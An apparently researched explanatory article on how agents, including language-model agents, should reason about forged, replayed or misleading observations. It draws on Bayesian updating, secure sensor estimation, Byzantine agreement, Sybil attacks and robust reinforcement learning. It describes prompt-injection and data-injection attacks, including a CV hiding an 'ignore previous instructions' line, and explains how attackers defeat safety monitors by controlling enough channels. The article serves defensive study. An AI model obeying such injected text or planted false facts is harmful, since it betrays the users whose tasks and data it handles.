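# Building an agent's world model from observations that may be forged

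## What an agent can know when it sees the world only through messages

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in response. Examples include a drone that steers by satellite positioning and a language model that reads a person's email, searches the web and runs programs for them. Each learns about its surroundings only through its inputs, which are position readings for the drone and text for the language model. These inputs are usually fairly reliable, but someone who can write to them, or tamper with them on the way, can make the agent act on false information.

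Control engineers encountered forged observations in physical machines well before language models could act. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) lists some known attacks on sensors, such as false GPS signals, sound that disrupts a gyroscope, and electromagnetic interference aimed at a magnetometer. Language-model agents face the same problem in text, where forging an observation requires only typing.

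The discussion below uses one invented example. Every night, an agent uploads a company's sales file to a web address. One evening, a notice appears in its input stating that the address has been retired and that files should now go to a different one. The service may really have moved, or someone may have forged the notice to get the sales file. The agent has to decide how much to believe the notice.

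### States, observations and beliefs

The *true state* is how the environment actually is. Here, either the old address is deprecated or it is still in use, and the agent never sees which. Instead it gets an *observation* (older writing on agents often calls this a "percept"). In this case the observation is the notice, which arrived over a *channel*, the email account.

An observation also has *attributes*, the properties it appears to have besides its content, such as a sender's name, a time, a label marking it as a tool's output, or a style of writing. It matters who sets each attribute. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines each field of an email, assuming that the mail service is honest. The service generates the sender field and the message's identifier, while the writer of the email controls the subject and the body.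 The writer also has full control over the style, which researchers exploit when they test agents. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) describes planting malicious passages among an agent's search results in three styles: formal with many citations, neutral like a news agency report, and hedged like a rumour.

The agent's *world model* is its representation of the true state and of how that state changes. Its *belief state* assigns a probability to each possible true state, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. Before the notice, the agent's belief state might be 0.05 for "deprecated" and 0.95 for "in use".

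This vocabulary comes from the partially observable Markov decision process, a framework that the control theorist Karl Johan Åström described in 1965. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026) applies it to language-model agents. There, the hidden state includes things like the contents of remote databases, and the observations are printed output, web responses and error codes. The fit is imperfect because a language model does not keep a table of probabilities that anyone can read, though some software keeps one for it. The belief state is best treated as a standard for what an agent with this evidence ought to think, whatever is going on inside it.

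### The update

When an observation arrives, the agent should revise its belief state by Bayes' rule. In words: take the old belief and shift it to allow for how the world may have changed since, including through the agent's own last action. Then multiply the probability of each state by how likely this observation would be if that state were the true one. Then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. As a formula, which Mostafavi gives in nearly this form:

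$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(o \mid s'', a)\,\sum_{s} T(s'' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}$$

Here $b$ is the old belief state, $b'$ is the new one, $a$ is the action just taken, and $o$ is the observation just received. $T$ is the transition rule, the probability of moving from one state to another. $O$ is the observation rule, the probability of each observation in each state.

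For the notice, suppose that nothing about the address changes during the evening, so that $T$ drops out. Suppose also that an honest channel delivers such a notice with probability 0.9 if the address really is deprecated, and with probability 0.01 if it is not (services do send mistaken notices now and then). Then

$$P(\text{deprecated} \mid \text{notice}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.01} = \frac{0.045}{0.0545} \approx 0.83$$

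One message has taken the agent from 5% to 83%. If the channel is honest, that is exactly right.

### Who chooses the message

That calculation relies entirely on two numbers, 0.9 and 0.01, which describe a channel with no opponent on it. Using them assumes that the observation rule is fixed and honest, meaning that an indifferent process turns the state of the world into a message at known rates. A forger instead chooses the observation for its effect on the agent.

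Bayes' rule remains valid, but an agent that ignores how a message was chosen can draw the wrong conclusion from it, even when the message is true. Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* starts with the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and reveals a goat. If the contestant only rules out door 3, doors 1 and 2 seem equally likely to hide the car. But the host would never have opened the contestant's door or the one with the car, and a contestant who accounts for this will see that switching to door 2 wins two times in three.

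Their other opening example is closer to the present subject, because it shows that what a listener should conclude from a true answer depends on how the speaker chose it. Two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will be executed. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the others who will die, and the jailer truthfully answers "c". If the jailer tosses a coin whenever both b and c are doomed, a's chance of living stays at one third. If the jailer dislikes naming c and does so only when there is no choice, the same answer means that b will live and a will die. If the jailer prefers to name c, a's chance of living rises to one half.

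Grünwald and Halpern state that an agent may safely ignore how a message was selected if the message is equally probable in every state compatible with it. They find that this condition, called "coarsening at random", rarely holds. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) also traces the error to ignoring the selection mechanism, and it proposes update rules for agents that don't know the mechanism, as is usually the case when facing a forger. However, Grünwald and Halpern assume that the agent's observations are accurate, and a forger, unlike the jailer, can send false messages.

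### Ways for an observation to mislead

Forgery in the plain sense is fabrication, where the attacker, not the upload service, wrote the whole notice. An *altered* notice began as a real one. The service did announce a move, but someone along the route replaced the new address with their own. For sensors, Andersson and Dán write this as the genuine reading plus whatever the attacker adds, which is zero when the sensor is clean. Alteration can be harder to deal with than fabrication, because most of the message will pass checks.

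In a *replay*, the attacker resends a genuine old notice as if it were current. The wording and the author are real, and only the time is false. *Joint Attack Detection and Secure State Estimation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Forti, Battistelli and colleagues, 2016) mentions the industrial form, in which an adversary records a plant's sensor data and later plays them back.

A *stale* observation can contain the same text without anyone cheating. For example, the agent may still rely on last year's notice, stored in its memory, after the service has moved back. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) addresses this kind of reliance on old evidence in language-model agents. In principle, the transition rule $T$ handles staleness because it weakens old beliefs as the world has time to change. But it can do so only if the agent knows when the observation was made, which a replay conceals.

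An attacker can also delete a real deprecation notice. The agent then has no message to inspect, but the absence of a notice is still evidence. With the honest rates above, an evening without a notice should lower the belief in "deprecated" from 0.05 to about 0.005. If the agent allows a 10% chance that someone is blocking notices, the belief should fall only to about 0.01. Forti and colleagues model this with a probability that a reading reaches the monitor at all, which covers both packet loss and deliberate jamming. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM agents security duality* that an attacker can withhold information selectively, by cutting off what an agent can look up or verify in one chosen part of its task.

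The last kind of observation is *true but misleading*. An attacker might forward a genuine notice about another product's upload address, or relay every report of an outage but no report of a repair. Each item would pass any test of its truth, because the attacker, like the jailer, deceives only by choosing which true items to send.

### False facts and false instructions

So far the attacker has only tried to change what the agent believes. If the agent runs on a language model, the attacker can also try to give it orders. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter has a language model score job applications, and one candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The model should treat that line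 as material to assess, but may obey it instead. The line is a *prompt injection*, meaning text placed in an agent's input so that the agent takes it for an instruction with authority. This can work because a language model receives everything as one run of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing in that mechanism separates instructions from data.

Now suppose a second candidate claims a degree that no university awarded. This CV contains no hidden instructions for the model to obey or refuse. The model scores the application as the recruiter asked, but the false degree makes the score wrong.

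Xu and colleagues name these two failures separately. "Instruction boundary collapse" is the model's failure to keep commands apart from content. "Untrusted observations" is its failure to check whether the content is authentic and reliable, which lets an attacker change the agent's beliefs without issuing any instruction. Choi and colleagues draw a similar line inside the agent's input, which they divide into instructions, trusted data (the sender field, the name of the tool that ran) and untrusted data (the body of an email). In an instruction injection, the agent behaves almost as if the attacker's text were among its instructions, and drops the user's task for the attacker's. In what they call agent data injection, it behaves almost as if the text were trusted data, so it continues the user's task but relies on information from the attacker, such as a comment that seems to come from a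 project's maintainer. A plain lie in the body of an email can mislead the agent without being mistaken for trusted data, because the agent can attribute it to the right sender and still believe it.

The upload notice needs no command either. It can state that a new address has replaced the old one, and an agent trying to do its job will send the file there. Training an agent to ignore orders in its incoming mail does not prevent this. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports a test of AI-written compliance documents in which falsified facts got through nearly every time with most models, while orders to override the instructions succeeded much less often.

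Real attacks mix instructions with false claims. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that asks for an employee's details and, to make the request look legitimate, falsely states that the reader's AI assistant has full authorisation to process them. OpenAI concludes that filtering out such input becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The company uses "prompt injection" broadly enough to cover false claims, and one of its everyday examples is an email whose misinformation leads an agent to hand over bank statements. The narrower sense, which covers only planted instructions, is more useful here because an agent can be good at refusing orders from strangers and still believe whatever they tell it.

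### The notice again, with a possible forger

To allow for forgery, the agent needs an observation rule with the forger in it. The simplest is a mixture. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that an attacker controls the channel. Then

$$P(o \mid s) = (1-\varepsilon)\,P_{\text{honest}}(o \mid s) + \varepsilon\,P_{\text{forger}}(o \mid s)$$

For industrial plants, Forti and colleagues use a closely related model in which a fake reading replaces the real one with some probability.

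Suppose there is a 10% chance that an attacker controls the email account, and that such an attacker always sends the notice, whatever the truth. If the address is deprecated, the notice arrives with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.91. If the address is still in use, it arrives with probability 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109. So

$$P(\text{deprecated} \mid \text{notice}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.91}{0.05 \times 0.91 + 0.95 \times 0.109} = \frac{0.0455}{0.149} \approx 0.31$$

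The agent now gives a probability of 0.31 that the address is deprecated, compared with 0.83 for the trusting agent. Allowing for a forger hardly changes the chance of a notice when the address is deprecated (0.9 becomes 0.91), but makes a notice eleven times as likely when the address is not deprecated. The notice was strong evidence only because honest channels rarely send false ones, and a forger sends them all the time.

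The message also raises the probability that an attacker controls the channel, from 0.10 to 0.1/0.149, or about 0.67. An unlikely claim is some evidence that the claim is true and some evidence that an attacker sent it. For the same reason, Forti and colleagues keep a running probability of attack alongside the estimate of the plant's state.

The result depends heavily on the 10%, and there is no obvious place to look that figure up. At 1% the posterior would be 0.70, and at 50% it would be 0.09. An engineer can measure how honest messages behave by watching the channel in normal use, but mostly can't measure how a forger would behave. Andersson and Dán have this problem with their attack detector. They can estimate its false alarm rate from ordinary data, but they have too few examples of real attacks to know how many it misses, so they give the miss rate its own probability distribution.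 Still, setting $\varepsilon$ to zero is also a guess, and a bad one for an inbox that strangers can write to.

### A second notice

An hour later another notice arrives with the same claim. If it comes through the same email account, the attacker controls either both messages or neither. We can generously assume that an honest service decides independently each time whether to send a notice. Two notices then arrive with probability 0.9 × 0.9² + 0.1 = 0.829 if the address is deprecated, and 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 ≈ 0.100 if it is not. The posterior probability that the address is deprecated is about 0.30, slightly lower than before, and the probability of an attacker has risen to 0.73.

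If the second notice instead arrives through an independent channel with the same properties, such as the service's own status page, each notice counts in full. The two probabilities are 0.91² ≈ 0.828 and 0.109² ≈ 0.0119, and the posterior is 0.79.

| Received so far | Belief in "deprecated", trusting every channel | Belief allowing a 10% chance of an attacker on each channel |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0.05 |
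| One notice | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| Two notices, same channel | 0.998 | 0.30 |
| Two notices, independent channels | 0.998 | 0.79 |

Repeating a notice on the same channel does not corroborate it, so a third or a thirtieth would not help. If the address is still in use, the chance of seeing any number of notices is at least 0.1, because there is a 0.1 chance of an attacker, who would always send them. If the address is deprecated, the chance of seeing them is at most 1. Any string of notices can therefore multiply the odds of deprecation by at most ten, which would raise a starting belief of 0.05 only to just under 0.35. A more accurate service would not raise this limit; only a lower chance of an attacker or a different channel would.

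This depends on the attacker keeping control of the account from one message to the next. In the formula of Forti and colleagues, each time step has its own chance of a fake reading. If every message from the email account carried a fresh 10% risk of forgery, a second notice there would be as strong evidence as one from the status page. Andersson and Dán instead use the probability that a sensor is under attack after one reading as the starting point for the next. That seems to fit a stolen password better, since a thief who has it for one message will normally have it for the next.

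It also depends on the second channel actually being independent. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* gives the usual definition: given whether the claim is true, one source's report does not change the probability of another's. Two mailboxes open to the same thief fail this test, as do two websites that copied the same false announcement. If control of one mailbox always comes with control of the other, the calculation is the same as for a single channel, and the answer is 0.30 again.

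The rule about repetition has an exception for sources that may be unreliable but are not deceptive. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, reviews a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in which a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random. In one example, each source has a 10% chance of being reliable, and otherwise reports "deprecated" one time in ten regardless of the facts. If the agent initially assigns a probability of 0.05 to the deprecation being real, two such reports from one source raise it to 0.39, while one report from each of two independent sources raises it only to 0.19. A random answerer would seldom give the same unusual answer twice, so the repetition is evidence that the source is reliable. Landes compares this with a model by François Claveau, in which an unreliable source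 always gives the same answer. In that model, reports from two independent sources always confirm a claim more strongly than repeated reports from one. A forger who always sends the deprecation notice behaves like Claveau's unreliable source. If unreliable sources in the earlier example reported "deprecated" every time instead of one time in ten, a second report from the same source would not change the agent's belief.

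## Comparing independent sources to recover the true state

How much the agent should trust the upload notice depended on a guess about how likely an attacker was to control the email account. Researchers in control theory and distributed computing have a way to avoid that guess. They assume only that at most a certain number of sources are compromised, then work out what an agent can know no matter how those sources behave.

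As long as enough sources remain uncompromised, the agent can recover the true state exactly, even if the attacker knows everything about the system, including its defences, and can report values of any size.

### A system with an attack term

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, set out the standard version of the problem. One of their motivating cases is an attack of January 2000 in Queensland, Australia, where someone broke into the controllers of a sewage system and released a million litres of sewage into a park, a river and the grounds of a hotel. Their model is

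$$x^{(t+1)} = A\,x^{(t)}, \qquad y^{(t)} = C\,x^{(t)} + e^{(t)}$$

Here $x^{(t)}$ is the true state at time $t$, a list of $n$ numbers. The matrix $A$ describes how the state changes from one step to the next, and $C$ describes what each of the $p$ sensors would read if nobody interfered. The attack term $e^{(t)}$ is zero for every clean sensor and can take any value for a compromised one. The agent knows $A$ and $C$ but not which sensors are compromised.

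Fawzi and colleagues call $q$ errors *correctable after $T$ steps* if some procedure can recover the exact starting state from the first $T$ rounds of readings. The procedure must work for every starting state, every choice of at most $q$ compromised sensors, and every sequence of false values. Recovering the starting state is enough because $A$ determines every later state from it.

### Five thermometers, then six

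Suppose that five thermometers measure the same tank, which stays at 20°C. An attacker controls two of them and sets both to 30. The agent receives 20, 20, 20, 30 and 30, and knows that at most two thermometers are compromised. If the tank were really at 30°C, three of the readings would have to be false, which is more than the limit allows. So the tank is at 20°C. (An agent that averaged the readings would have got 24.)

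With six thermometers, three of them compromised, the readings are 20, 20, 20, 30, 30 and 30. Whichever temperature is correct, exactly three readings are false, so the agent can't tell from the data which one to believe. Waiting doesn't help, since the attacker can keep reporting 30 indefinitely. A sixth thermometer therefore doesn't allow the agent to tolerate a third compromised one, because that requires seven thermometers.

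| Readings (the tank is at 20°C) | Assumed limit on false readings | False readings if 20°C is true | False readings if 30°C is true | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 30, 30 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 20°C |
| 20, 20, 20, 30, 30, 30 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Undecided |
| 20, 20, 30, 30, 30 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 30°C, which is wrong |

In the last row, the assumed limit is too low. The attacker controls three of the five thermometers, but the agent assumes that at most two are compromised, so the same reasoning leads it to the wrong temperature with no sign of an error.

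The limit covers the worst case, in which the false readings agree. If three compromised thermometers out of six reported 12, 30 and 45 while the other three reported 20, the agent could still settle on 20, because any other temperature would require at least five false readings.

### The condition for exact recovery

Thermometers in one tank all measure the same thing, but most systems have sensors that measure different things. To cover these, Fawzi and colleagues take any two possible states and look at the difference between them, $z$. If the difference would show up in the readings of only $2q$ sensors, an attacker who controls half of those can make them read as they would in the other state. Then $q$ sensors support one state, $q$ support the other, and the remaining sensors read the same either way. So the agent can recover the state only if every difference shows up in more than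 $2q$ sensors at some point during the $T$ steps:

$$\left|\,\mathrm{supp}(Cz)\cup \mathrm{supp}(CAz)\cup\dots\cup \mathrm{supp}(CA^{T-1}z)\,\right| > 2q \quad \text{for every } z \neq 0$$

Here "supp" means the set of sensors whose readings the difference changes. Fawzi and colleagues prove that this condition is sufficient as well as necessary. With a single time step, it also defines an error-correcting code, which adds redundant numbers to a message so that the receiver can repair up to $q$ wrong ones. Unlike the designer of a code, an engineer can't choose the redundancy and has to work with the physical system as it is.

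A difference can show up in at most $p$ sensors, so $q$ must be less than $p/2$. For almost all choices of $A$ and $C$, the system reaches the largest such $q$ after $n$ steps, and taking readings for longer doesn't raise it.

Later authors usually state the condition as *2s-sparse observability*, where $s$ is the number of compromised sensors. A system has this property if the remaining sensors still determine the state after any $2s$ are removed. The number is $2s$ because the agent must allow for $s$ sensors that are actually compromised and another $s$ that the attacker can make look compromised.

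Real machines are often exceptions to results that hold for "almost all" systems. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle on a flat surface with eight sensors, two for position and two for velocity along each of two axes. Eight sensors would typically allow three to be false. But velocity sensors can't detect a difference in position alone, so a difference along one axis shows up only in the two position sensors for that axis. If those two disagree, the agent can't tell which is right, so strictly this vehicle can't tolerate even one compromised sensor. Whether a system has enough redundancy therefore depends on how many sensors would reveal an error in each quantity.

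### Finding the compromised sensors

The best procedure is to find the smallest set of compromised sensors that would explain all the readings. It succeeds whenever any procedure can. But Fawzi and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. If 10 of 40 sensors might be compromised, there are about 850 million possible sets of ten to check.

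They therefore propose a faster method that minimises the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of sensors that have one. For the thermometers, this means taking the median. The method works only under a stricter condition: for any difference between states, every group of $q$ sensors must carry less than half of the total effect. *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) reports that substitutes like this are still the normal approach, and lists the estimation of attacks on a few sensors among the field's current topics.

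Both methods assume that the attacker stays with the same sensors. Fawzi and colleagues justify this by arguing that taking over a sensor is slow compared with estimating the state, and that an attacker is unlikely to give up sensors already compromised. *Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter for Cyber-Physical Systems against Adversarial Attacks* (Chang, Hu and Tomlin, 2015) considers an attacker who falsifies only one sensor at a time but attacks each in turn. Every sensor eventually gives a false reading, so looking for a small set of compromised sensors fails, even though most readings are true. The paper mentions traffic networks in which anyone who gets in at one point can send commands to every intersection. Its method looks for a small number of false readings at each time step, and can provably correct as many as the original method.

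### When the sources also talk to each other

The agent with the thermometers receives every reading directly. The problem is harder when several agents have to reach the same conclusion and a dishonest source can tell them different things. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a commander who sends an order to lieutenants, where the commander and any of the lieutenants may be traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

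With three generals, a single traitor is enough to prevent this. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 reports having been told to retreat. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, Lieutenant 1 has to attack. But the commander may instead be the traitor and have sent two different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, and so has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who receives "retreat" has to retreat. So if the commander is the traitor and sends these two orders, one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats.

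Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The commander sends the order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two which order he received, and each then takes the majority of the three values. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant still has two true copies and at most one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they have the same three values and reach the same decision.

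Lamport and colleagues show that coping with $m$ traitors takes at least $3m+1$ generals. If fewer were enough, three generals could each simulate a third of the larger group and so solve the three-general problem, which is impossible. They also show that requiring only approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of each other, doesn't make the problem easier.

Tolerating two traitors takes seven generals, while tolerating two false thermometers takes only five. The extra generals are needed because a traitor can give different reports to different listeners and misreport what someone else said.

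If the commander signs his orders and nobody can forge his signature, Lieutenant 2 can't invent an order to retreat. A lieutenant who sees two conflicting signed orders knows that the commander signed both, and once the lieutenants have shown each other the orders they received, they can all fall back on the same default. Lamport and colleagues find that unforgeable signed messages make the problem solvable for any number of generals and traitors.

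However, the generals can reach agreement on something false. A signature shows which thermometer sent a reading of 30 and that nobody changed it on the way, but not whether the reading is correct. If three of the six thermometers are compromised, signing the readings does not help the agent decide which ones to believe.

### Acting safely without knowing the state

When an attacker controls too many sensors for exact recovery, the readings usually still rule out most states. Tan and colleagues call a state *plausible* if at most $s$ compromised sensors could account for all the readings. A system is $k$-sparse observable if the state can still be determined after removing any $k$ sensors. If the system is $2s$-sparse observable, only the true state is plausible. If it is only $s$-sparse observable, there may be several plausible states, but only finitely many. If it is not even $s$-sparse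 observable, there can be infinitely many, and the agent may be unable to tell whether an attack is happening.

In their vehicle simulation, an attacker controls three of the eight sensors, one each for the x position, the x velocity and the y position. The vehicle's state consists of its position and velocity along the x axis, followed by its position and velocity along the y axis, and its true starting value is (1, 1, 1, 1). The attacker simulates a second vehicle that starts at (2, 2, 2, 1) and sends the readings it would produce.

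Four states are plausible. The x position and x velocity must both be 1 or both be 2, because a position that changes at one speed doesn't fit a sensor reporting another. The y position may be 1 or 2 in either case. The y velocity must be 1, because the attacker controls neither of its sensors. But the guarantee of finitely many plausible states doesn't cover this vehicle. If the attacker had chosen a different three sensors, including both for the x position, every x position could have been plausible.

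The controller then stops trying to identify the true state. At each step, it makes the smallest change to the planned command that meets the safety condition for all four plausible states. The true state is one of them, so the vehicle stays within its limits. Similarly, an agent that can't tell which upload address is correct can hold the sales file until someone confirms the address. The file will be late, but it won't leak. This approach needs an action that is acceptable in every plausible state, and sometimes there is none.

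Tan and colleagues have since worked on making this practical. In *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025), they warn that once the attacker exceeds the limit for exact recovery, the value with the most votes may be the attacker's. Finding all the plausible states is NP-hard, so they calculate a cautious bound on the command directly, which is faster but restricts the vehicle more than necessary. In *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025), they extend the method to nonlinear systems and mention that the linear version had already worked in a quadrotor experiment.

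Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, disputes this limit, arguing that the state is correctable even when more than half of the sensors are compromised, provided that the system is s-sparse observable. But the theorem behind this claim shows only that the true state is somewhere in a list of candidates, and Liu accepts that the agent can't pick it out if it appears only once. One of Liu's two reconstruction methods therefore looks for a value that several groups of sensors produce. Liu considers this method very hard for an attacker to defeat, but it doesn't seem hard for one who coordinates the false readings. Three thermometers that all report 30 agree with each other just as well as three that all report 20, and Tan and colleagues' attacker only had to simulate one imaginary vehicle.

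### When a safety guarantee fails all at once

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, October 2026) concerns a common way to use a learned controller that nobody can fully verify. A monitor watches the system and switches to a simpler, verified fallback controller when the state gets too close to danger. Earlier safety guarantees for this design depend on the monitor reading the true state or making random errors at a known rate. But in a mobile phone network, many measurements come from handsets, which an attacker can buy.

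Al-Eryani considers a monitor that intervenes only once the system has left a defined safe zone, and shows that with noise-free measurements its guarantee depends on sparse observability. If $q$ channels are compromised, the channels left after removing any $2q$ must still determine everything relevant to safety. If one more channel is compromised than this condition allows, the guarantee fails because the attacker can produce two histories with identical measurements, one safe and one heading for overload. No monitor reading those channels can tell them apart, however accurate its model or powerful its computer.

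Al-Eryani simulated a ring of six cells with eight measurement channels. This system tolerates one compromised channel, and the simulated attacker had two. The outcome depended on how the monitor used the ambiguous data:

| Monitor | Highest load (1 is overload) | Switched to fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts one consistent state, which the attacker chooses | 52.9 | Never |
| Ordinary least-squares estimate | 0.77 | Step 14 |
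| Considers every consistent state | 0.58 | Step 13 |
| Switches as soon as the data are ambiguous | 0.23 | Step 5 |

The first monitor's estimate of the load kept falling while the real load went out of control. The ordinary estimate happened to be good enough against this attack, but it carries no guarantee. The monitor that considers every consistent state has a guarantee, because the true state is always among them. However, it can lose availability, because an attacker who can push the system to the edge of the safe zone can force a switch to the fallback at any time and may keep the network on it.

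Al-Eryani found that the requirement can be easier to meet if the monitor recovers only enough of the state to decide whether the system is safe. Defining safety by the total load on the network, for example, raised the number of compromised channels the monitor could tolerate from one to three, but some other definitions brought no improvement.

The other finding concerns channels the attacker can't touch, such as counters inside the base station. With two of these counters, the system still tolerated only one false handset channel, but with three it tolerated false data on all six at once, because the three counters determine the state on their own. The monitor then no longer needs to compare sources and can rely on the counters alone.

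### How many sources are compromised?

All of these results take the maximum number of compromised sources as given. That may be reasonable for an industrial plant, because the engineers installed the sensors, know how many there are, and can judge how hard it would be to reach several of them. Suppose each of five sensors has a 10% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. The chance that more than two are compromised is then under 1%. But if one password gives access to all five, the chance is 10%, and the same majority rule provides no protection. The agent therefore still has to guess probabilities to decide which limit to assume.

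Outside a plant, the agent may not know how many sources it has. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), points out that computers on a network know each other only by identities, such as names, addresses or cryptographic keys, and one party can have many of them. He calls forging extra identities a Sybil attack. If a system can tolerate a third of its identities being dishonest, and each attacker presents ten, it can tolerate only one dishonest participant in thirty.

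The agent could test whether two identities belong to different parties by setting tasks that a single computer couldn't do for both, but Douceur shows that one attacker can still pass as many participants. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten. If the agent doesn't test everyone at the same moment, an attacker can reuse one computer for any number of identities. Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones is no better, because once an attacker has enough accepted identities to meet the requirement, they can vouch for any number of others.

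Douceur concludes that without a central authority to certify identities, a large system can't realistically prevent one party from posing as many. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* finds that certification is the most frequently cited solution, but notes that the authority must ensure that each party gets only one identity, and that Douceur offers no method for doing so. Website addresses show the difficulty, since each address is unique but one person can register fifty.

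Web pages that copy one another cause the same problem without any false identities. Suppose the upload agent searches for the current address and finds nine pages. Five give a new address, and four give the old one, which is still correct. If an attacker forged one of the five and the other four publishers copied it in good faith, then five of the nine sources count as false under the theorem, and an agent that counts pages will choose the wrong address.

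Counting independent origins would be better than counting pages. Suppose four pages give an old address and one forged page gives a new one. If the four pages are independent, the agent has four honest sources against one forgery. But if all four copied the vendor's documentation, it has one source against one, and comparing them can't show which address is correct. The age of the pages matters too, since after a genuine move the outdated pages may well outnumber the correct one.

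Al-Eryani suggests a way to treat sources that an attacker partly controls, such as a total computed correctly from inputs the attacker chose. The engineer sets a limit on how far an attacker could shift each channel's reading, instead of marking the channel as trusted or compromised. This makes sense for the load on a phone network, but it's less clear how to measure how far someone could shift a web page.

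Al-Eryani also applies the argument to monitors that judge software agents only by the messages those agents send. If the attacker can influence every message, such a monitor can tolerate no compromised channels.

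## Training an agent to act well on false observations

Comparing sources doesn't help an agent when an attacker can alter everything it observes. Most reinforcement learning researchers who have studied this case try to train an agent that does well even when it acts on false observations, instead of trying to identify those observations.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible over time. The result is a *policy*, which gives the probability of each action for each state the agent sees.

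### The state-adversarial decision process

The standard way to add an attacker comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward rule $R$, a transition rule $p$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Zhang and colleagues' *state-adversarial* version adds a sixth part, $B$. For each true state $s$, the set $B(s)$ contains the states that the attacker may show the agent instead. The attacker is a function $\nu$ that picks one of them:

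$$\nu(s_t) \in B(s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t)), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The agent's policy $\pi$ chooses an action based on the false state $\nu(s_t)$, but the environment's next state depends on that action and the true state $s_t$. For example, a car with a falsified GPS position steers by that position but moves from its true one, so it can hit a wall.

In experiments, $B(s)$ usually contains every state in which each number differs from its true value by at most $\epsilon$. This $\epsilon$ is called the *perturbation budget* and is unrelated to the earlier $\varepsilon$, the probability that an attacker controls a channel. Under this budget, the attacker can change every sensor at every step, but only slightly, whereas the attacker in control theory could send any value through a few sensors.

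### Why there may be no best policy

An ordinary decision process of this kind has a policy that is at least as good as any other in every state. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a policy may not exist when there is an attacker. Their proof uses an example with three states, but a one-step version of the upload problem shows why.

Suppose the agent scores 1 for sending the file to the right address and 0 otherwise. The attacker can show it either "deprecated" or "in use", whatever the truth. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the agent uses the new address after seeing "deprecated", and $q_2$ the probability after seeing "in use". If the old address is deprecated, the attacker shows whichever message makes the agent less likely to use the new one, so the agent scores $\min(q_1, q_2)$ on average. If the old address is still in use, the attacker shows whichever message makes the agent more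 likely to use the new one, so the average score is $1 - \max(q_1, q_2)$.

| Policy | Score if deprecated | Score if in use |
|---|---|---|
| Believe the message | 0 | 0 |
| Always use the new address | 1 | 0 |
| Always use the old address | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No policy is best in both states. Another of Zhang and colleagues' results is that, for any policy that doesn't randomise, the coin toss does better in at least one of the states. The policy that would be perfect without an attacker is the worst of the four. An agent with a belief about the address can still choose the policy with the best average, but it then has to justify the belief. With the earlier probability of 0.05 for "deprecated", it would always use the old address.

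### Penalising sensitivity to small changes

Although there may be no best policy, Zhang and colleagues show that an attacker can do little harm to a policy that acts almost the same on every observation the attacker could substitute:

$$\max_{s}\left\{V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_\pi(s)\right\} \;\le\; \alpha \,\max_{s}\,\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)$$

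$V_\pi$ is the policy's expected reward without an attack, and $\tilde V_\pi$ is its expected reward under the strongest attack. $D_{TV}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities the policy gives to any set of actions in the two cases. The constant $\alpha$ depends only on the discount factor and the largest possible reward.

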